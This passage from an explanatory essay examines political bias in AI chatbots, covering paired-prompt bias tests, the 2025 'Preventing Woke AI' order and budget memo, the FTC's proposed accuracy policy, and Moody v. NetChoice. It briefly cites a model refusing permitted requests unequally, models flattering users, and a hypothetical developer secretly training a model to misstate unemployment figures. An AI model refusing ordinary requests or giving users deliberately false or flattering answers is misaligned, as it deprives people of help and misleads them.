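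It is also hard to identify the opponent. ABC told the FCC that universal equal time was infeasible and pointed to California's primary for governor, which had 60 candidates. A chatbot that answered a question about one of them by criticizing the other 59 would be useless. Even with two candidates, a list of Lind's flaws would not answer the man's question.

However, one feature of the equal-time rule suits a chatbot well. A station owes time only to rivals who ask for it, so the rule requires equal treatment on request rather than equal coverage. If a model followed the same rule, a woman who asked for the flaws in Lind's plan would get an answer as thorough and blunt as the one the man got about Ortega's.

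### Three meanings of balance

People who call a chatbot balanced can mean at least three things. Balance within an answer means each reply presents the competing views fairly. Balance across mirrored requests means the model treats opposite requests alike, even if each reply is one-sided. Balance across all users means the model's replies to everyone, taken together, favour neither side.

A paired-prompt test gives a model mirror-image political requests and compares the answers. Suppose a tester asks for the flaws in Ortega's plan and then, in a new conversation, for the flaws in Lind's. The model lists five flaws for each plan, with a cost estimate for every flaw, and neither answer includes a defence of the plan. The model passes the test because it treats the two requests alike, but neither answer is balanced on its own.

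Now suppose the developer fixes that by training the model to end each answer with the plan's strengths. The model now writes that Ortega's plan "will drive firms out of the state" but that "some critics worry" about the cost of Lind's. Each answer contains both sides, so a reviewer reading either alone might well approve it. The pair fails because the model states one candidate's flaws as facts and the other's as opinions.

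Neither version guarantees balance across all users. If 900,000 people ask about the flaws in Ortega's plan and 100,000 ask about those in Lind's, the original model produces 4.5 million criticisms of her plan and 500,000 of his. This nine-to-one ratio comes entirely from what people asked. To even it out, the developer would have to make the model give worse answers to people curious about Ortega's plan or criticize Lind's to people who had not asked. Either would be worse than the imbalance. The totals are a poor target for training, but they are still worth monitoring because a sudden change could reveal an error or a campaign to manipulate the model.

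### What developers have measured

*Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did.

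OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, code and homework. It would be more useful to know what share of the political answers were biased, and whether the biased ones leaned the same way.

Anthropic ran a paired-prompt test the following month, described in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025). It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, analysis and humour. A Claude model graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and engaged, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether either was a refusal.

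| Model | Even-handed across pairs | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Sonnet 4.5 scored very differently on two of the standards, treating mirrored requests alike 94% of the time but bringing in the other side in only 28% of cases. The 28% is not necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay usually doesn't want the rebuttal included. But both figures are accurate, so a company could advertise the first while a critic objects to the second.

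Anthropic wrote the test, graded it with its own model and scored near the top, so the result could reflect favouritism. It published the prompts so that others could repeat the test, and the models' scores for even-handedness stayed similar when it used GPT-5 as the grader. This makes simple favouritism less likely, but it doesn't rule out a slant that both graders share, which is a real possibility if developers train on similar text.

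Human judges avoid that problem but introduce others. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a slant. Models that score above 90% on paired prompts can be seen as slanted because the two methods measure different things. A model could treat every mirrored pair alike and still give a left-leaning answer to a single question, such as whether the state should raise the minimum wage. A paired-prompt test only works for requests that have an opposite, and many of the questions people ask don't have one.

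### When the evidence favours one side

Balance can also mislead people about facts. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. By following a professional norm of fairness, the reporters gave readers a false picture of the science.

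Mirrored requests have the same weakness. If Ortega's figures add up and Lind's plan is $2 billion short, a model that criticizes both equally harshly is wrong about one of them. The model should use the same method on both plans, checking the arithmetic, applying the same standard of evidence, and reporting what it finds. The answers may then differ a good deal, and a grader that compares only length and tone could mark the honest model down. Whoever writes the pairs therefore has to decide which disputes have two defensible sides, and the test results depend on those decisions. Applying the fairness doctrine required a similar judgment about which issues were "controversial".

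*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, but that developers can approximate neutrality at three levels. In a single response, a model can decline to answer, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views, or say openly that it is taking a side. Across the system, a developer can apply one standard to every request and disclose the biases it knows about. Across the market, people can choose among models with different leanings.

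Every option has a drawback. Refusing keeps the model's views out of the conversation but leaves the user without an answer. Listing the reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Offering a choice of models helps only people who know how the models differ. The proposal is still more practical than a general promise of balance, because a developer can choose a different technique for each kind of request. The model should plainly state Ortega's flaws to the man who asked about them and note where the evidence is disputed. If he asks which candidate to vote for, the model has better reason to withhold its own view and present the case for each.

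A developer can make these choices in its behaviour specification, publish its prompt pairs and let critics argue about them. Federal agencies now also ask for neutrality in the AI they buy, and an official enforcing that requirement must decide which requests are true opposites and which views are reasonable. Those decisions leave as much room for political motives as deciding whether *The View* is news.

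## The US "unbiased AI" purchasing rules and the FTC's accuracy proposal

The FCC has leverage over ABC because ABC's stations need licences. AI developers have no such licence, so a government that wants to change how models answer political questions needs other leverage. The Trump administration has tried using federal agencies' spending on AI and the law against deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

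### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on July 23, 2025, saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order allows agencies to buy large language models, the type behind chatbots, only if the models follow two principles.

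The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

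That exception makes the rule milder than it sounds. It lets a model write a speech in favour of racial quotas when an official asks for one. A developer that wants its model to write "undocumented" rather than "illegal" immigrants could arguably keep that preference by publishing the instruction. The order tells the White House budget office to let vendors show transparency by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. It is less clear whether disclosure would protect a vendor whose model openly favoured a "dogma", because the ban on manipulating answers has no exception of its own.

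The ban on built-in judgments also covers only what developers do intentionally. A developer has not broken that part of the rule if its model leans left because the training text did, which Ceron and colleagues' results suggest can happen.

The order cites three incidents without naming the companies. One model, asked for images, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a historical error, which an agency could check against a history book. The second is unequal treatment of equivalent requests, which an agency could detect with a paired-prompt test. The third is a moral judgment that most people would find absurd, but an agency could object to it only by making a moral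 judgment of its own.

### What vendors have to disclose

On December 11, 2025, the budget office's director, Russell Vought, turned the order into instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers any large language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where the budget office only encourages agencies to apply it.

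Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things: its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and an account of anything done in training that affects factual accuracy. It can ask for the results of bias tests, and the memorandum gives pairs of political prompts as an example. It can also ask about any change the developer made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. That wording covers the European Union's rules and, read literally, Colorado's.

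Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. They should write the relevant requirements into each contract as conditions of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, a vendor terminated for non-compliance must pay for the removal of its model. The order has no expiry date, but the memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director extends it.

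The memorandum doesn't require a model to give both sides equal space, and it doesn't set a passing score. An agency can collect test results from several vendors and still have no official way to tell which models are neutral enough. Vendors can therefore try different approaches, which was an aim of the order, but officials can also apply the standard more strictly to a company they dislike.

### The draft contract clause

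The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has been writing standard terms to carry out these instructions. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Contractors objected, and GSA published a much-revised version on June 17, 2026.

The new version applies only when a model processes government data and exempts models built into common products such as word processors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA dropped the first draft's reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. A contractor would pay removal costs only after receiving written notice of a violation and failing to fix it, and the government would have to explain the basis for its finding. These terms would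 protect a company accused of ideological bias by letting it at least see the charge and answer it.

In another respect, the clause goes further than the memorandum. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), it would forbid contractors from intentionally introducing partisan or ideological judgments through training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts or the documents a model consults. These cover almost every stage at which a developer shapes a model. Each stage involves choices, so the clause's effect would depend heavily on how officials interpret "intentionally".

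The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of the changes but called it unworkable to require contractors to pass obligations on to developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so a contractor may have no agreement with the developer that could include those obligations. GSA took comments until August 3 and described the draft as a way to gather feedback before deciding on further action (GSA, 2026). It does not appear to have issued a final clause.

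### The government as a customer

A hospital that orders a leaflet on vaccines can insist on accuracy and send back a draft it finds slanted, while the printer remains free to print something else for other customers. A federal agency buying a chatbot for its staff is in much the same position. The order relies on this distinction between buying and regulating when it states that government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF, who oppose the administration's wider policy, accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government buys. The government can justify the order without relying on scarce frequencies, as in broadcasting, or on any special feature of AI.

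The distinction weakens if the terms of a federal contract change the models that other customers get. A developer could meet the government's requirements with a separate system prompt, which costs little and leaves other customers' models unchanged. If it instead retrained the model and sold that version to everyone, the government's preferences would reach private users. Trump has said he wants this, and at the signing he urged all American companies to join him in rejecting what he called Marxism in technology.

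The law limits how far the government can take this. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups fighting AIDS to adopt an official policy against prostitution in exchange for funding, because that condition reached beyond the funded programme. By the same logic, an agency may refuse to buy a model that gives its staff slanted answers. But a threat to cancel the contract because of what the developer's public chatbot writes about the president would look much more like regulation. It would also resemble the retaliation that Judge AliKhan thought ABC could probably prove.

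### From marketing to deception

The FTC's proposal concerns models sold to everyone. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to write one, as part of an effort to limit state AI laws. The statement relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

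The FTC's argument starts with advertising slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The agency reads these slogans, along with the basic appeal of a tool that answers questions, as a promise that the system aims for the best output that technology and resources allow.

The FTC argues that consumers rely on this promise, citing a finding that they accept AI answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. It does not claim that people always want accuracy above all else. Users may expect a model to balance accuracy with brevity and clarity, and they can ask for something deliberately inaccurate, such as a story, as the privacy association IAPP notes.

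According to the FTC, a company defeats that expectation if it secretly steers answers towards a goal that users neither asked for nor expect. The law firm Steptoe quotes the main example, in which a developer trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question to correct supposed "historical injustices". Steering counts whatever the company's motive, even if it is to satisfy public opinion or a state law. The FTC points to Colorado's AI act, under which companies can be liable for discriminatory results.

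The proposal exempts errors caused by the limits of the technology, so a model that accidentally cites a nonexistent court case does not violate the policy. It also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect.

Finally, a company can avoid deception by clearly disclosing that it prioritizes objectives other than those users requested or would expect, according to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A sentence deep in the terms of service would not be enough. So the FTC would not ban a left-wing or right-wing model, but it would expect the developer to advertise it as one.

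The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ended on July 31. The official record still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final version would not be binding law. Policy statements are normally the weakest form of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) points out, although a company that ignored one would risk an investigation.

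### What can be said for it

The case for some rule of this kind is strong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan or a medicine can't see the developer's instructions, and often can't tell a distorted answer from an honest one. Nobody else is likely to see the answer. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he wanted to hear from businesses and consumers about the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

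Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, criticizes much of the proposal but agrees with its starting point. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he writes that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers' objectives differed materially from what those people reasonably expect. He also supports the FTC's position on motives, fine print and accidental errors. The International Center for Law & Economics, which warns against excessive regulation of AI, also accepts that AI providers are generally subject to the Act.

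The evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is thin. According to Sayyed, the FTC's main support for the claim is one news report describing an employee's remarks. He suggests that the agency use its power to demand information from companies to find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether the distortion occurs. That seems an obvious step before announcing an industry-wide policy.

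### No unaltered model to go back to

The FTC's language of "steering" and "suppression" implies that a model would be accurate if its developer left it alone. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues, as the three advocacy groups did, that no such model exists. The FTC treats post-training as a possible source of distortion, but much of a model's accuracy also comes from it, because a raw text predictor repeats the false patterns in its training data along with the true ones.

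The law firm's lawyers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three included Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Nobody could show that one list was a worse output produced for a hidden purpose, because there is no correct list to compare it with.

Developers make choices even about how models answer factual questions. When a model is unsure of a date, it can guess or answer "I don't know," and the developer influences how often it does each. More guessing produces more answers and more errors. The exemption for technical limits is therefore less clear-cut than it seems, because the number of accidental errors depends partly on design decisions. Models also tend to flatter users, and a developer that trains them not to is overriding what some users want in order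 to make the answers more accurate.

ZwillGen also disputes the idea that fairness and accuracy conflict. Developers trained early facial recognition systems mostly on white men's faces, and the systems performed worse on women and people with darker skin. Better training data improved performance for those groups and made the systems more accurate overall. But the Viking images cited in Trump's order show that a developer pursuing diversity can also make a model less accurate. To know which has happened, an official has to check the model's outputs rather than look for the word "equity" in a design document.

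For these reasons, a rule cannot work if it measures distortion against what a model would have produced without intervention. They are also reasons to doubt a general promise of neutrality, whether an agency demands it or a developer advertises it.

### A rule against falsified facts

They do not defeat a narrower rule. No flat map can show both the shapes and the sizes of countries correctly, so every mapmaker has to choose what to distort. But a mapmaker who secretly moves a town closer to the motorway because a hotel owner paid for it is still cheating customers. Proving this requires only the town's true location and evidence of the payment, not an undistorted map.

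Suppose Ortega wins her election for governor, and unemployment in her state reaches 6%. A developer that supports her secretly trains its model to say the rate is 4%. An investigator can show that the answer is false by looking up the official figure, and can show that the company did it on purpose with training examples or employees' messages. The evidence of intent matters because a model working from last year's data might give the same wrong number by accident. Neither step requires knowing what the model would have answered before post-training.

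Suppose the model gives the right figure but always adds that unemployment was 8% under the previous governor. If both figures are correct, the answer is slanted but not false. To punish it, the FTC would have to decide how much context a fair answer needs, and that kind of judgment made the fairness doctrine so easy to abuse. A narrow rule should not cover this answer. Most political slant is probably of this kind, so the rule would cover only a small share of what worries the administration, though that share is the worst part.

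Sayyed similarly recommends confining the policy to matters the FTC can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it identified or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. He would not have the agency treat the viewpoint or persuasiveness of advice as true or false. ZwillGen would rely on an even older principle, that a company must have evidence for what it claims about its product. The FTC has already used that principle against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer".

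The FTC still has to identify the promise that the company broke. If a developer advertises that its model reports official statistics unaltered, the false 4% makes the advertisement false, and the case is simple. If it advertises only a "thinking partner", the FTC has to show that consumers understood this as a promise about facts. Sayyed argues that the agency's own 1983 policy treats slogans like these as harmless exaggeration and requires evidence, such as surveys, when an implied promise is not clear from the words. The 90% figure shows that people rely on answers, but not what they believe about how companies train models. If surveyed, most people would probably say that they expect a chatbot to refuse some dangerous requests but not to falsify unemployment figures, though the FTC has not shown this.

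### Whose ideology counts

Trump's order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and describes it as including critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The FTC's examples include "equity" and the correction of historical injustices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF object that this singles out one side of a political dispute, which the First Amendment forbids when the government regulates private speech. They add that a future commission could use the same power to declare that a model had suppressed accuracy about vaccines or climate science.

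A rule that named no targets would avoid part of this objection. The budget office and GSA moved toward this by removing the references to DEI, but the FTC's draft did not. Sayyed finds the imbalance in the draft's exemptions as well as its examples. A user who gets an unannounced safety refusal hasn't received what she asked for, and neither has one whose answer reflects a hidden commitment to equity. He argues that the FTC should require disclosure in both cases or neither, unless it has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. This test is sensible because the outcome would depend on what consumers believe instead of what officials think of the cause.

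The comparison with newspapers is harder to answer, because after *Tornillo* the FTC could not order the *Miami Herald* to correct its slant, and in 2024 the Supreme Court extended similar protection to platforms' choices about users' posts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the FTC would become an "arbiter of truth" for other kinds of speech too. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations also urge the agency to withdraw the proposal.

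Newspapers are still subject to the law on deception. A paper that lied to advertisers about its circulation would be making a false claim about what it sells, and punishing it would not require judging its editorials. The narrow rule has to be limited in the same way. It can punish a developer for describing its product falsely, but probably not for a false statement about unemployment that contradicts nothing the company told its customers. Some dishonest developers would therefore go unpunished, as some dishonest newspapers do.

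### Disclosure in place of balance

Both attempts let companies avoid a violation by telling people what they have done to the model. Disclosure has clear advantages over a duty of balance. Officials don't need to decide which views deserve space, and developers can make models with different values as long as they describe them honestly. The reason for making stations disclose paid items also applies to hidden instructions in a private chat.

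The wording of a disclosure matters, however. Courts allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product. Sayyed thinks the FTC would go beyond this if it made a company adopt the government's view that the company's design puts "ideology" ahead of users. He proposes a safe harbour for companies that give an accurate, factual account of their objectives in their own words. The FTC also wants disclosures to be persistent and prominent. A banner above every answer warning that the model "may prioritize other objectives" would meet that demand, but it would be true of every chatbot and users would soon stop noticing it.

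The documents that Trump's order accepts as disclosure are much more useful. A system prompt shows the model's standing instructions, specifications show what the developer was trying to achieve, and test results show how far it succeeded. Each can reveal something the others leave out. For example, a model may not follow its specification, and test results can show that. But vendors would give these documents to the agencies that buy from them, and neither the order nor the budget office's memorandum requires anyone to publish them.

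Disclosure also undermines the FTC's case against state laws. The agency argues that federal law overrides a state law that forces companies to deceive consumers. But a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users so, which by the FTC's reasoning could prevent the deception. As Sayyed points out, Colorado's law would then not conflict with federal law.

Most people won't read a system prompt before asking about childcare or unemployment, but they can still benefit if journalists, researchers and competitors do. That requires companies to publish the instructions themselves, not just a warning that they exist.

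## Moody v. NetChoice and proposals to treat chatbots as common carriers

Disclosure rules let a developer sell a slanted model as long as buyers know about the slant. A viewpoint-neutrality mandate goes further by forbidding companies to treat speech differently based on the opinion it expresses. Texas and Florida passed such laws for social platforms in 2021, and some politicians have since tried to hold chatbots to a similar standard. The best precedent for these proposals is the telephone company, which must connect callers regardless of their politics.

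### What a telephone company owes its callers

Telephone, telegraph and railroad companies are common carriers, which means they must carry everyone's messages, goods or passengers without discrimination. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, a common carrier's service has to be of public interest, and in many cases the company must also dominate its market. In return for serving everyone, carriers get certain legal immunities. If a man slanders his neighbour over the phone, for example, the neighbour can sue him but generally can't sue the phone company.

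A common carrier can still express opinions. Brookings' *Social Media Companies and Common Carrier Status* points out that a phone company may take a public stand on proposed legislation, but it can't cut off customers who disagree.

A telephone company's duty as a common carrier is workable because every call has a caller and a recipient, and the company adds nothing to what they say. Equal treatment means selling lines to everyone on the same terms and delivering their words unaltered.

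### The argument for extending the duty to platforms

In 2021, Justice Clarence Thomas made the best-known argument for extending this duty, when the Supreme Court dismissed a dispute over whether President Trump could block his critics on Twitter. In a separate opinion, reprinted in The Federalist's *Read Clarence Thomas's Roadmap to Reining in Social Media Giants* (2021), he wrote that if private companies' concentrated control over online speech is part of the problem, doctrines that limit their right to exclude may be part of the solution. *What's in a Name?* (2023), by the law professor Christopher Yoo, explains that the common carrier label is attractive because it might let government limit a platform's right to exclude users without violating the First Amendment.

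Eugene Volokh, another law professor, developed the idea in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021). He worries that companies can turn economic power into political power by excluding material that is central to public debate. *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers?*, an extract on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, starts with the Postal Service, which could not constitutionally refuse to deliver publications by the Ku Klux Klan or opponents of vaccines. Volokh asks why a private company with comparable reach should be free to do so.

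Volokh makes the case for common carrier treatment mainly for hosting, which means keeping a user's material available to people who look for it. A duty limited to hosting would require YouTube to keep up a father's video opposing a childcare plan, but not to recommend it. Volokh calls even this "just a tentative case" in *A Cautionary Note on Treating Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, partly because he values owners' right to decide whom they serve.

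Critics reply that platforms have never behaved like phone companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Pitfalls of Platform Analogies* accepts that the comparison has force, since both build networks that connect people and some platforms have great market power. But platforms, unlike phone companies, moderate what they carry. Bhagwat (2022), in *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers*, argues that platforms don't fit the definition of common carriers and that lawmakers shouldn't classify them that way.

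### Texas, Florida and two appeals courts

Florida's SB 7072 covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. It bars them from removing or demoting a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes and from demoting posts by or about political candidates, and it requires them to apply their rules to users consistently. Texas's HB 20 covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. It forbids them to "censor" a user's expression because of its viewpoint, and its definition of censoring includes demoting a post or cutting off its income. Both laws require platforms to explain removals to the user.

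Texas's lawyer told the Supreme Court that, under the viewpoint rule, a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda but could not remove posts supporting the group without also removing those opposing it.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, joined another industry group in challenging both laws, and trial judges blocked them in 2021. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law blocked, reasoning that a platform that removes a post is acting on its own views about what deserves an audience. But the Fifth Circuit sided with Texas, holding that moderation is "not speech" and that even if it were, the state could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

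### What the Supreme Court said about curation

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine justices agreed to set aside both rulings on procedural grounds. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, so the courts had to determine everything the laws covered and weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered little beyond the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Nobody had established whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail or Uber.

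Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why the Fifth Circuit was wrong about those main feeds. She relied on *Tornillo*, *Turner* and a 1995 decision that let the organizers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston turn away a gay and lesbian group. Newspaper editors, cable operators and parade organizers all select other people's speech and combine it into something of their own, and a law that forces them to include more changes the result. In contrast, the Court had let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets, because the mall's owner wasn't expressing anything that the leaflets could alter.

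Kagan put the feeds in the same group as the parade. Facebook and YouTube carry most of what users submit, but Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of content as hate speech in one quarter of 2021. Individual posts come from users, she wrote, "but the larger offering is the platform's". She also rejected Texas's reason for the law, to correct a slant against conservatives. The government can enforce competition law to widen people's choices, but it may not "un-bias" private speech to reach the balance it prefers.

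The Moody opinion leaves open whether passing on direct messages involves enough editorial choice to count as expression. If it doesn't, a law could perhaps treat a messaging service like a phone company. The opinion also does not cover feeds whose software responds only to what each user does online, without applying any content standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) therefore interprets the decision as protecting only curation that enforces a platform's own rules.

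### Barrett's question about AI

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but questioned whether the First Amendment protects all automated moderation. If people decide to remove posts that promote a candidate and write software to find them, she reasoned, the First Amendment protects the removal because the software carries out their choice. She was less sure about software that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to decide what is hateful.

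Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt, noting that even the people who build AI systems often can't say why a system made a particular decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* highlighted that four justices had raised the question, one short of a majority. Alito also complained that the majority had brushed aside the common-carrier argument, and Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering it.

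Barrett was discussing AI that sorts other people's posts, but her distinction is also useful for chatbots. A developer that writes "do not endorse candidates" into its behaviour specification and trains the model to comply resembles the people in her first example. A developer that rewards whichever answers users rate highly, and accepts whatever political leanings result, is closer to her second. Most developers do some of each, so a court that adopted her distinction would have to examine how a company trained its model.

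### What the lower courts have done since

The Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court to find out which activities HB 20 covers, according to Law360's *5th Circuit Remands For Lower Court Review Of Social Media Moderation Law* (2024).

In June 2026, Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida refused to decide the Florida case for either side without a trial (*Order Denying Summary Judgment*, 2026). Florida had argued that algorithms choose posts to keep users watching, without human judgment. Hinkle answered that people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them, so the First Amendment covers feeds shaped by both. He added that a platform that mostly shows people whatever holds their attention might face much heavier regulation.

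Hinkle also thought two parts of the law were probably too vague. The first requires platforms to apply their rules consistently, but he wrote that consistency "is often in the eye of the beholder", and a platform could face severe penalties if a jury later disagreed with it. The second, read literally, forbids a platform to place a candidate's post either above or below other posts, which is unavoidable in a feed.

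Platforms that are treated as editors can lose immunity for what they recommend. A girl died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that, according to her family, TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held in 2024 that if such recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not protect them, because it covers only information from someone else. The Second Circuit had ruled the other way in an earlier case about Facebook. Huddleston warns in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* that the Third Circuit's reasoning will discourage platforms from using algorithms to moderate at all. Still, the reasoning is somewhat fair, because common carriers get immunity in exchange for giving up control over what they carry, and a platform that claims an editor's control has a weaker case for that immunity.

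### Texas's AI act and Missouri's presidents

Drafts of HB 149, Texas's general law on AI, extended HB 20's approach to AI with a clause that would have forbidden online services to use AI to block, demote or otherwise discriminate against users because of their political speech. The legislature dropped the clause before passing the act in 2025. The law, in force since January 2026, instead forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. This adds little protection against private companies, because most of those rights limit only the government.

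The clause was also aimed at AI used for moderation. It would have protected Texans if an automated filter buried their posts, but it would hardly have applied to what a chatbot writes.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected to what chatbots themselves had written. He sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, from best to worst, had reportedly put Donald Trump last. He demanded internal documents, suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers, and questioned whether they deserved a legal protection he described as meant for neutral publishers. One weakness of his inquiry was that Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

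Bailey presumably meant Section 230, but as Huddleston notes, its text does not require platforms to be neutral. Section 230 is also unlikely to cover a chatbot's own answers, whether or not they are neutral.

### A message without a sender

Bailey's example shows why common carriage doesn't fit chatbots. When a phone company drops a call, it wrongs the caller, whose message never arrives. In Bailey's example, a user asked for a judgment and the model composed one. No president had sent a message through the chatbot, so a carrier's duty to treat senders equally gives no guidance on what the answer should have been.

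Even a fairer ranking would have put someone last. Hinkle found the same problem with Florida's rule on candidates. The chatbot could have declined to rank the presidents, or described each one's record and left the ranking to the user, and either might have been better. But a law that forbids a company to favour one message over another can't determine which response is best, because every response requires the model to choose what to write.

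A stricter mandate would be worse. Kagan listed posts that platforms could no longer disfavour under HB 20, including ones that support Nazi ideology, recommend phony treatments for diseases or encourage teenage suicide. A platform that obeyed would at least be passing on what other people had written, whereas a chatbot under the same rule would have to write such material itself. It would have to encourage teenage suicide as readily as it discouraged it.

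The millions of people whose writing a model learned from are a poor match for a common carrier's senders, because the model usually blends their words beyond recognition and none of them asked it to deliver anything. The comparison is stronger when a chatbot searches the web and summarizes newspaper articles, since it could systematically leave out newspapers with a particular political leaning. Even then, the chatbot is selecting and condensing other people's work, which looks more like curating a feed than connecting a call.

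In some tasks a model acts much like a carrier. If a father asks a chatbot to translate his angry letter to the school board into Spanish, the model's job is to convey his meaning to the board. If it softens his criticism because its training favours teachers' unions, it fails him much as a phone company would by garbling his call. Faithful delivery is a sensible duty when a model translates, transcribes or sends messages for a user, provided the task is lawful.

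Some people who want more regulation of chatbots also doubt the comparison with public forums. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues for age checks and parental controls, and thinks chatbots may receive weaker constitutional protection when they work more like tools than speakers. But he also writes that a chatbot "is no more a 'modern public square' than a child's diary". Texas and Florida relied on platforms' likeness to a public square when they argued for treating them as common carriers, an argument Alito thought deserved serious treatment but did not endorse. Whether a model's answers count as speech is a separate dispute. Even if the First Amendment did not protect chatbots at all, a Texas law ordering them to carry all messages equally would have no effect, because they have no messages to carry.

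### Customers instead of senders

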